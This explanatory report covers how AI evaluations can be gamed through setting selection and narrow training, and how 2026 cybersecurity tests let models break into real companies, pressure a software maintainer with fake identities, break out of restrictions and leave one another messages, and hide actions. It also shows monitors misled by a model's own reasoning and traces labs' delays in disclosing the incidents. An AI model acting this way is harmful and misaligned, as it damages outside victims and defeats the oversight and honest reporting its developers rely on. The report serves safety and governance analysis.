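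Even when several settings are equally good, picking the one with the highest score can raise the reported result. Suppose a model would score 60% on average in each of six settings, and chance moves each result up or down by about 3 points. The highest of the six results will be almost 64% on average. NAAIMES recommends choosing settings with one part of the test and reporting the score on another part that the evaluator has not used for tuning. This removes the advantage of a lucky setting, but a lab could still repeat the whole procedure several times and publish only the best result.

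A common standard makes selective reporting harder but gives labs a fixed target to train for. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's earlier set of tasks, points out that only 14 tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one more success would raise the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. A lab could buy similar tasks from data suppliers and train on them. The post doesn't claim that labs do this to improve their METR results, since they have commercial reasons to train on programming and cybersecurity anyway. But a model with such training may do better on the test than on unfamiliar work.

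Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a lab that knows what kind of test to expect can still train on similar tasks.

#### Shared logs

A second evaluator who has the complete record of a test can apply different scoring rules without paying to run the model again. METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it knew which runs involved cheating. Nobody could have recalculated the result if METR had recorded only the number of successes. NAAIMES recommends keeping the model's inputs and outputs, any judge's decisions, the software version and all the settings.

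Publishing everything would reveal the test questions, and some logs contain dangerous information about weapons or cyberattacks. When members of the network met in San Diego, they had not agreed on how much to share, according to UK AISI. A trusted second evaluator could read such logs in confidence. But the evaluator couldn't tell from the logs whether the lab had left out any runs, so the lab would also have to state before the test how many runs it planned and how it would score them.

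#### Fixed reference runs

Evaluators can also test the same older model before they test a new one. If one gets 50% and the other 40%, they know their methods differ, even if they don't yet know how. This is an easy way to find a broken tool or a badly hosted model.

If two evaluators' scores for the same model differ by 10 points, they can't simply add 10 points to the lower evaluator's later results, because a harness may suit one model better than another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in one of the two harnesses METR used, and GPT-5 did better in the other.

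NAAIMES suggests a similar check, in which the evaluator compares early results with the developer's published scores and investigates large differences. If the evaluator looks for mistakes only when its own score is lower, it will correct errors that lower the score but leave those that raise it, which biases the results in the model's favour.

#### Independent re-runs

A new run by another organisation can reveal selective reporting and errors in the original test. If it uses new tasks of the same kind, it can also show whether a lab has trained too narrowly for the old ones. But a new run takes much more time and money than reading logs. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, and ARC Prize's run of Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

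Re-runs on small sets of tasks can detect only large differences. If a model passes 46% of 156 tasks, its result on another 156 tasks of equal difficulty could differ by up to about 11 points by chance. A 5-point gain from training for the test would therefore probably go unnoticed. A second evaluator could detect smaller gains by using more tasks, but it would have to write them, keep them secret and replace them once labs had learned what they were like.

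## How did a shared test environment lead to break-ins at real companies?

When two organisations test a model under different settings, they usually get a misleading score. In 2026, a mismatch over whether the test machines were connected to the internet led AI models to break into the systems of real companies. The tests took place in an environment built by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking skills for several competing labs.

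### A chain of small errors

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester hides a piece of information (the flag) on a computer and asks the model to break in and find it. The exercise should run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems. Labs usually switch off a model's misuse filters for these tests, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

The best-known exercise in this case tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describe how it went wrong:

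1. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.
2. Irregular's machines did have internet access, and neither company knew it.
3. The name Irregular had invented for the company matched a real web address. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but the real site was little known and the check missed it.
4. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead.
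5. Neither company had verified the connection carefully beforehand, and neither was watching the runs live.

Irregular had told the models the internal addresses of the simulated company, but Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where else they could look. The false statement about the internet added to the problem by giving the models a reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Designers of such tests include realistic details on purpose, so a website that looks convincing is not necessarily real.

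Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a misunderstanding and a misconfiguration. The companies misunderstood each other if Anthropic wanted the machines kept offline and Irregular thought this exercise needed internet access. If both wanted the machines offline and somebody set them up wrongly, it was a technical mistake that neither company caught. Irregular describes the access as unintentional, which fits a technical mistake better. Neither company's account explains who was supposed to confirm that the connection was closed.

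Two companies can be more likely than one to miss such a mistake if each inspects less carefully because it expects the other to do it. Suppose one careful inspector would find 90% of open connections. If two companies each find only 50%, together they would find 75%.

The schedule left little time for inspection. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations across several models. The runs that went wrong for Anthropic each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The longest would take up nearly half of a 72-hour schedule and over two-thirds of a 48-hour one. Irregular does not blame the deadline for its mistakes, but it makes inspecting the machines beforehand or reading long logs afterwards harder.

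### How rare were the break-ins?

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found that six of them, about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins, at three organisations in total. Irregular puts the rate at "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". The two figures are compatible, but Anthropic's covers only its own models, while Irregular's appears to cover its advanced exercises for all its customers.

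Neither figure shows how likely a break-in was when the connection was open and the name matched a real company. If Irregular had run that exercise 400 times with Opus 4.7, for example, the four break-ins would be 1% of runs.

The problem was hard to find because it occurred in so few runs. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six affected runs. Even a reviewer who opened the right transcript might have missed the attack, because it usually came late in the run, after hundreds of turns.

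Anthropic's first count was also too low. Its search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and these included a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this first scan flagged, and Anthropic found no further case as serious. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

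### How the models reacted to signs that their targets were real

The three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth involved three models:

| Model | What it did | How it reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took login details and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
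| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, a research model, had stopped on its own, but it warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. In later experiments, Anthropic restarted the research model from points within the same run. The model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

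Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. To test whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as coming from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

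Anthropic also edited the transcript to strengthen the signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then mentioned this possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. Only a plain statement that a computer was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of cases.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise, because the company had the right name and the test machine could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. A clear statement of what it was allowed to attack might therefore have prevented the most damaging of the three incidents, even with the connection open.

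These experiments restarted the models partway through runs that had already begun to go wrong. The models may have been continuing earlier bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often the models would attack a real target in a run started from the beginning.

### The labs' and Irregular's accounts

OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had been told in their prompt that they had no internet access, and a fictional name again matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website and operated it with login details it had found. Irregular found no effects beyond that site's data.

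The environment also served Meta and Google. Irregular writes that the incident involved "a few" of its customers, but it doesn't name them or give figures for each lab. Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts are therefore the main evidence of what the models did.

Irregular says all the later disclosures stem from the issue Anthropic disclosed first, and that this issue arose in a single exercise. But Anthropic describes three incidents in three different exercises. The accounts can be partly reconciled if the other labs' incidents all came from the exercise with the matching name, while two of Anthropic's came from elsewhere in Irregular's environment.

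But the more important fault was the open connection, which all of Anthropic's incidents had in common. The matching name played no part in Mythos 5's decision to publish a package or in the research model's scan of 9,000 targets. An evaluator that only chose its fictional names more carefully would leave the connection open.

The cases are easily confused in press coverage. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* links the matching name to Mythos, but Anthropic says the model was Opus 4.7. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that the models did not escape from their environment. Whether a model escaped affects the remedy, because a stronger sandbox can stop a model from forcing its way out, as OpenAI's models did in the separate Hugging Face incident, but gives no protection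 if somebody has left the sandbox connected to the internet.

#### Was the setup or the model at fault?

Irregular argues that the incident isn't evidence of anything notable about any particular model, because the real site's security was so weak that most frontier models could have broken in. This is a reasonable argument about skill, but models also differ in how willing they are to attack. Anthropic built a simulated exercise with some of the same features and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves.

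Anthropic changed its explanation over the summer. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 31 August it still blamed poor operational security, but it also blamed two problems with the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep its existing belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In September it acknowledged that its claims about what the models believed had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

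Both companies had reasons to prefer their first explanations. An operational failure reflects less badly on a lab's model, and a testing company would rather have one fault it has already fixed than a general weakness in its environment. Anthropic's later account is more persuasive partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic. Anthropic still places some blame on the test setup, because it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been isolated as intended.

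### Why did nobody check?

Although neither company gained from the open connection, both may have had too little reason to look for it, since outsiders would bear most of the damage from a break-in.

Suppose a check costs the two companies 10 in staff time and has a 1% chance of preventing a break-in that would do 2,000 of damage. It prevents 20 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if outsiders would bear 1,900 of the damage, the companies spend 10 to save themselves only 1 on average. They also can't count on the outsiders to demand better checks, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

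Publicity gives companies more incentive to find their own mistakes, because they expect to lose business or trust if others discover them. After the incidents, Anthropic paused all external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. An evaluator that might lose weeks of work because of an open connection has a stronger reason to look for one.

### The UK institute's tests

Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the labs' filters.

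AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Across 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and its figures come from a single difficult exercise in which every agent had internet access.

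In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it didn't explain what they were allowed to do with the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. That may have encouraged it to look elsewhere, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

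The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Evaluators normally treat each run as a separate trial, but runs with internet access can share information through public websites. One lab's model can then use access that a competitor's model has obtained.

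AISI had chosen its internet access setting itself, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood theirs. A clearer agreement with the labs about whether the machines had internet access would therefore have changed little at AISI. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed for the evaluation. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained it within about an hour.

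TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports one of AISI's further findings from October: explicitly telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not reduce the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, a plain statement that a computer was on the public internet had stopped the original attack, so a warning that works in one exercise may fail in another.

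AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If the newer models behaved better only because they recognised the test, they might behave worse when the target is real.

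### Agreeing on the setup and checking it

The evaluator, Irregular, plans to document the setup and assumptions of each exercise with its customers. This addresses the gap between what a lab writes in its prompt and what the evaluator's machines actually do. To work, the document must record the machines' actual settings, because one based only on what both companies intended would have wrongly listed "no internet access". OpenAI promised to review similar matters with its outside testers, including how they agree on scope, when they may enable internet access and what should make them stop a run.

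Checking the sandbox before each run catches mistakes that a document can repeat. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Under these rules, the sandbox by default has no internet access and can connect only to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox, under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. This test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

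The rules also require evaluators to confirm that an exercise has a solution. An impossible exercise wastes a test and can be dangerous, because a model that can't reach its intended target may start looking elsewhere, as both Opus 4.7 and the internal research model did. Irregular also plans to re-check its fictional names before each run, since somebody could register a matching web address after Irregular has designed the exercise.

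Three US government agencies published voluntary advice along these lines on 16 October. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they recommend doing a structured risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, and starting the run only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. These checks take time, so labs that want them may have to give evaluators more than 48 to 72 hours.

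Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If a model could break into 20 of 100 test networks in a sealed sandbox but 30 when it could download tools, a lab that saw only the first result would underestimate the danger. Anthropic's rules allow exceptions, but the lab and the evaluator first have to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. AISI said in August that its staff would have to justify internet access each time, and TecnoAndroid reports that the institute has since decided to run future evaluations without it.

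### Telling the model what is off limits

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model could attack. Anthropic now requires evaluators to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

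If a connection is open by mistake, a model that believes the claim that it has none may conclude that the websites it finds must be simulated. The instruction still applies whether or not a connection exists.

Instructions can lose their effect during a long run. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits shortly before Mythos 5 took harmful actions. The model stopped immediately in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a single sentence at the start might not have been enough. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a separate Anthropic test with several models, in which explaining the sandbox and its rules in the prompt reduced boundary crossings by 68% to 96%.

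### Watching runs as they happen

Live monitoring is meant to catch runs in which the earlier precautions fail. Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should continuously check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, using a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise. If the model exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the run.

Detecting a real break-in during a hacking test is difficult because the test is supposed to contain hacking. Irregular reports that most existing monitoring tools also flag the attacks the models are meant to carry out. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 141,000 runs, it would produce about 1,400 false alarms alongside six real ones. In a test that should have no internet access, evaluators can avoid much of this problem by flagging any connection to an outside address. That rule wouldn't work in tests like AISI's, where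 some outside connections were allowed.

A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated, which made the attack look permissible. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says that its newer live monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

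### Faults found months later

A fault in a shared environment can affect customers who don't know about it. Suppose a lab finishes an evaluation in April, and in July the evaluator discovers, while working for another customer, that the same machines had an open connection. If the first lab's contract requires notice only when its own data or accounts are affected, the evaluator might not have to tell that lab.

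A commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms to close this gap. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run's software version, network settings, permitted targets and safeguards. It would notify every customer whose runs had used a faulty configuration, even if it found the fault during another customer's test. Customers could also ask it to check whether their past runs had used that configuration.

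Such records might have made Anthropic's review easier. Anthropic had to search for runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and its first search missed the set that contained the fourth incident. With an accurate record of every run's network settings, it could have looked those runs up. But a record of the intended settings would have repeated the original mistake, so the evaluator would have to measure the connection for each run and record the result.

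Both companies promised further work on the case. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, for an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information. The Indian Express noted that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research was separate from this investigation. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by then. Irregular does not appear to have published its promised white paper on how to run such tests safely either.

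## Why do organisations delay telling one another about failures?

A lab that discloses a failure suffers most of the harm, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals. Suppose five labs have each had a failure that the others don't know about. Disclosing its failure would do a lab 10 units of harm through bad publicity and lost staff time. The disclosure would bring that lab 2 units of benefit, perhaps in advice from outside experts, and bring each of the other four labs 4 units, because they could avoid the same mistake.

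A lab that discloses alone loses 8, although the five labs together gain 8. If all five disclose, each loses 10 by disclosing but gets 2 from its own disclosure and 16 from the others', for a net gain of 8. But a lab that kept quiet while the other four disclosed would gain 16. Each lab does better by keeping quiet whatever the others do, and if all five keep quiet for that reason, none of them gains anything.

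### What the example leaves out

Legal liability can give organisations a much stronger reason to delay disclosure. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to the company that it may have violated state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record", and asked it to preserve all relevant evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the number of states at 15.

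The value of a reputation for candour gives labs a reason to disclose failures. Suppose a lab would suffer 20 units of harm if somebody exposed a failure it had hidden, and 8 on balance if it disclosed the failure itself. Disclosure then does less expected harm once the chance of exposure is above 40%. Employees and journalists can make exposure quite likely. OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial doesn't cover executives.

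The example also leaves out the victims. If a model has stolen a company's passwords, the company may gain far more than 10 from hearing about it at once, because it can change the passwords before somebody else uses them, but none of that gain goes to the labs.

Finally, a lab can warn a victim or a supplier without telling the public. Even a selfish lab will send a private warning if it gains more in goodwill than it loses by sending it. Private warnings are therefore likely to arrive sooner than public ones, as they did in the Irregular case.

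### The Irregular disclosures

Anthropic found its first three incidents in Irregular's test environment on 24 July 2026, one day after it began reviewing old tests. The news then spread over eight weeks:

| Date | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic | Its own review |
| 27 July | Irregular and two of Anthropic's three victims | Anthropic told them |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Irregular told it |
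| Late July | Google and Meta | Irregular told them |
| 30 July | The public, about Anthropic's models | Anthropic's post |
| 4 August | The public, about OpenAI's models | OpenAI's post |
| 5 August | The public, about Meta's model | Meta's statement to the press |
| 18 September | The public, about Google's model | Google confirmed a newspaper report |

Accounts differ on who told whom. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four labs in late July, but Anthropic writes that it notified Irregular. Anthropic's version fits the other evidence better. Irregular describes working with one customer before it disabled the exercise, and OpenAI dates Irregular's warning two days after Anthropic's. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.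 Anthropic therefore probably told Irregular, which then told the other three labs.

The private warnings took about a week. Anthropic and OpenAI each published six days after learning of their own cases, and Meta followed a day after OpenAI. But seven weeks passed between the first public disclosure and the last. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google did tell the authorities and made sure the three companies knew.

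Google's silence probably did its rivals little harm, since they already knew about the open connection and Irregular had closed it. In the example's terms, a fourth report of the same fault might bring each rival 1 instead of 4. The silence harmed the public more, because until September readers didn't know that Gemini had guessed a real company's password or used login details belonging to two others.

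An earlier warning could have prevented some of the break-ins. The first of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in April, and Google's took place in May. If either Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the open connection in April, Irregular could have closed it before Gemini used it. No warning came then because nobody had looked, not because anyone was hiding the problem.

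#### Why Irregular gave no total

On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether the three labs then known were the only customers affected. Its spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In its later post, Irregular wrote only that the incident involved "a few" customers, and explained that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google's case came out about a month afterwards, so that phrase did not mean every affected lab.

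Irregular may have owed its customers confidentiality, and even publishing the number of affected customers can identify one of them. If a supplier is known to test models for four big labs and three have come forward, giving the total as four identifies the last one. But Irregular's silence left other customers and possible victims unable to judge how far the problem extended. A contract could avoid this by allowing the supplier to publish the total after, say, 30 days, even if some customers have not come forward.

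### Hugging Face announced the attack first

OpenAI could not warn Hugging Face about the attack in July because it didn't know that its own agents were responsible. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had hacked it and that the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

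The date of the two companies' first contact is less certain. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, Reuters) reports that they first communicated on or around 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives OpenAI's account, taken from a conference talk, that it contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. Both dates could be right if the 16 July message led to no real exchange. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't say which.

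OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face within a day of learning about it, so the delay came mostly from slow detection. It had earlier signs of trouble. On 4 July, its agents overloaded an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI found that they had been using the server to break out of their restrictions and leave one another messages. It deleted the messages, cancelled the stolen login details and repaired the flaw a week before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

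It was also unclear which authorities OpenAI had told. Two days after its public statement, The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House cyber office and OpenAI whether the company had informed the US government. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by publication.

### Three delays in the Medicare case

In June an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the government spent on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The 97 days between the break-in and the prime minister's announcement fall into three parts:

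| Situation | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI had told an agency but the public didn't know | 10 to 24 September | 14 |

The second figure is a minimum, since the documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, initially dated the break-in to 18 July. OpenAI and the documents both date it to June.

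OpenAI has not explained the 29 days in detail. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even when the information is partial. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI had good reason to apologise by then, because Australia was considering new rules and Albanese had said an inquiry would examine possible criminal charges.

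A simple communication failure caused part of the final delay. OpenAI sent its email to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident low in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Staff had no obvious reason to leave the message unread, and a phone call to a named official would probably have saved several days.

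### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July is the best evidence that disclosure helps rivals. Anthropic started its review in response and found the first three incidents within a day. Anthropic's warning to Irregular then led to the discovery of the OpenAI, Meta and Google cases. None of the four labs had previously reported the problem.

The announcement also helped OpenAI find more of its own failures. It discovered the Medicare break-in while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The same review found that its models had gained unauthorised access to systems at three other Australian public bodies. OpenAI might have done this review without the announcement, but Anthropic could not have known that it needed a review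 of its own.

The second lab to disclose may also lose less than the first. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed ways its own incidents differed, including that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out. When OpenAI published on 21 July, it had no earlier disclosure to compare its own with. If a first disclosure reduces the harm of later ones from 10 to 5, a lab that discloses second still loses 3 on balance, but a modest fear of exposure is then enough to make it disclose.

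This chain doesn't show that labs disclose everything that would help others. Only the failures that somebody disclosed or exposed are available to count.

### Good reasons to wait

An investigator who publishes too early may get the facts wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections Hugging Face made to its account, including how long the attack had lasted and which outside organisations had been involved. Wrongly naming a company could harm it. OpenAI's first statement was also incomplete. According to MyJoyOnline, OpenAI added about a week later that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services.

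But Hugging Face's first notice was useful despite its gaps, because the company made clear that it was still assessing the damage. Waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI took at least 29 days to prepare its email to Services Australia, in which it wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said that the model had accessed some.

Even an organisation with no product to protect can take several days to pass on a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute noticed its own incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A lab in the same position could reasonably take as long to work out whose model had done what, but it could send a short first message in the meantime.

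Publishing can also harm the victims, because a description of a flaw may help criminals if the affected website is still online. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare portal without mutual agreement. The risk to victims is a reason to delay telling the public, but the victim needs to know quickly to repair the flaw.

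Customer confidentiality also limits what a supplier can publish, but the supplier can still warn the customers concerned. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share evidence such as transcripts, which would save them from negotiating over confidential material during an emergency.

### Sharing between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models.

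Such an agreement can change the calculation in the example. A lab that hides one failure while the others share theirs gains 16 instead of 8. If the others then exclude it, it loses a gain of 8 in every later round, so after two more rounds it is worse off than if it had been open. The threat of exclusion deters a lab only if the others would discover that it hid a failure, and they may never find out because failures inside a lab are hidden from outsiders.

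The agreement also leaves out many of the parties that needed a warning in 2026. The Forum is for companies that develop frontier models, so it doesn't include testing suppliers such as Irregular or victims such as Services Australia. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the Irregular incidents mentions the agreement, and OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular.

Competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another. In the United States and the EU, companies that exchange future prices or launch plans can break the law even if they never agree on a price. A warning that a supplier's machines have an open internet connection contains no such information. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

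A warning is more likely to raise competition concerns when it mixes technical and commercial information. Suppose a lab warns four rivals about a faulty sandbox and adds that the repairs will delay its next model by six weeks. The rivals need the warning, but they also learn that they can take longer over their own releases or charge more in the meantime. If all five labs then agree to postpone their models, a competition authority might object, even if their motive is safety. Having lawyers check each message for commercial details may delay an urgent warning. The labs could avoid much of this risk and delay by using a standard form that covers only the fault, the affected systems and the repair.

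### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

In September OpenAI set itself deadlines for telling the public about misaligned behaviour by its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that it had previously disclosed such cases ad hoc and had often waited until it could collect several in one report.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* lets employees flag incidents for the company's safety teams to assess. The target is six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which are harder to report, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The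 Medicare break-in would probably have been another, because it also affected an outside organisation and needed a long investigation.

OpenAI's disclosure framework would be more useful if it set separate deadlines for telling a victim and for publishing a full explanation. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had since started notifying affected parties immediately. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the industry has no common standards for disclosing misalignment, and that OpenAI hopes its framework will lead to them.

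### Reporting laws

Governments can make silence more expensive by requiring labs to report. If keeping quiet saves a lab 8 and the authorities would discover a hidden incident half the time, the penalty has to be at least 16. The main rules differ in their deadlines and in what they count as an incident:

| Rules | In force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
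| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

The EU deadlines come from the code, which labs can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names SB 53 and the EU code among the rules it is meant to satisfy.

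A 29-day delay would miss all these deadlines, but they apply only to incidents that qualify. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare and Irregular break-ins probably fall below these thresholds. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing.

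The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits break-ins better, though a company could dispute whether a few stolen passwords are serious. The Next Web argues that the wiki incident, in which agents filled a dormant site with posts, fits none of the EU categories cleanly.

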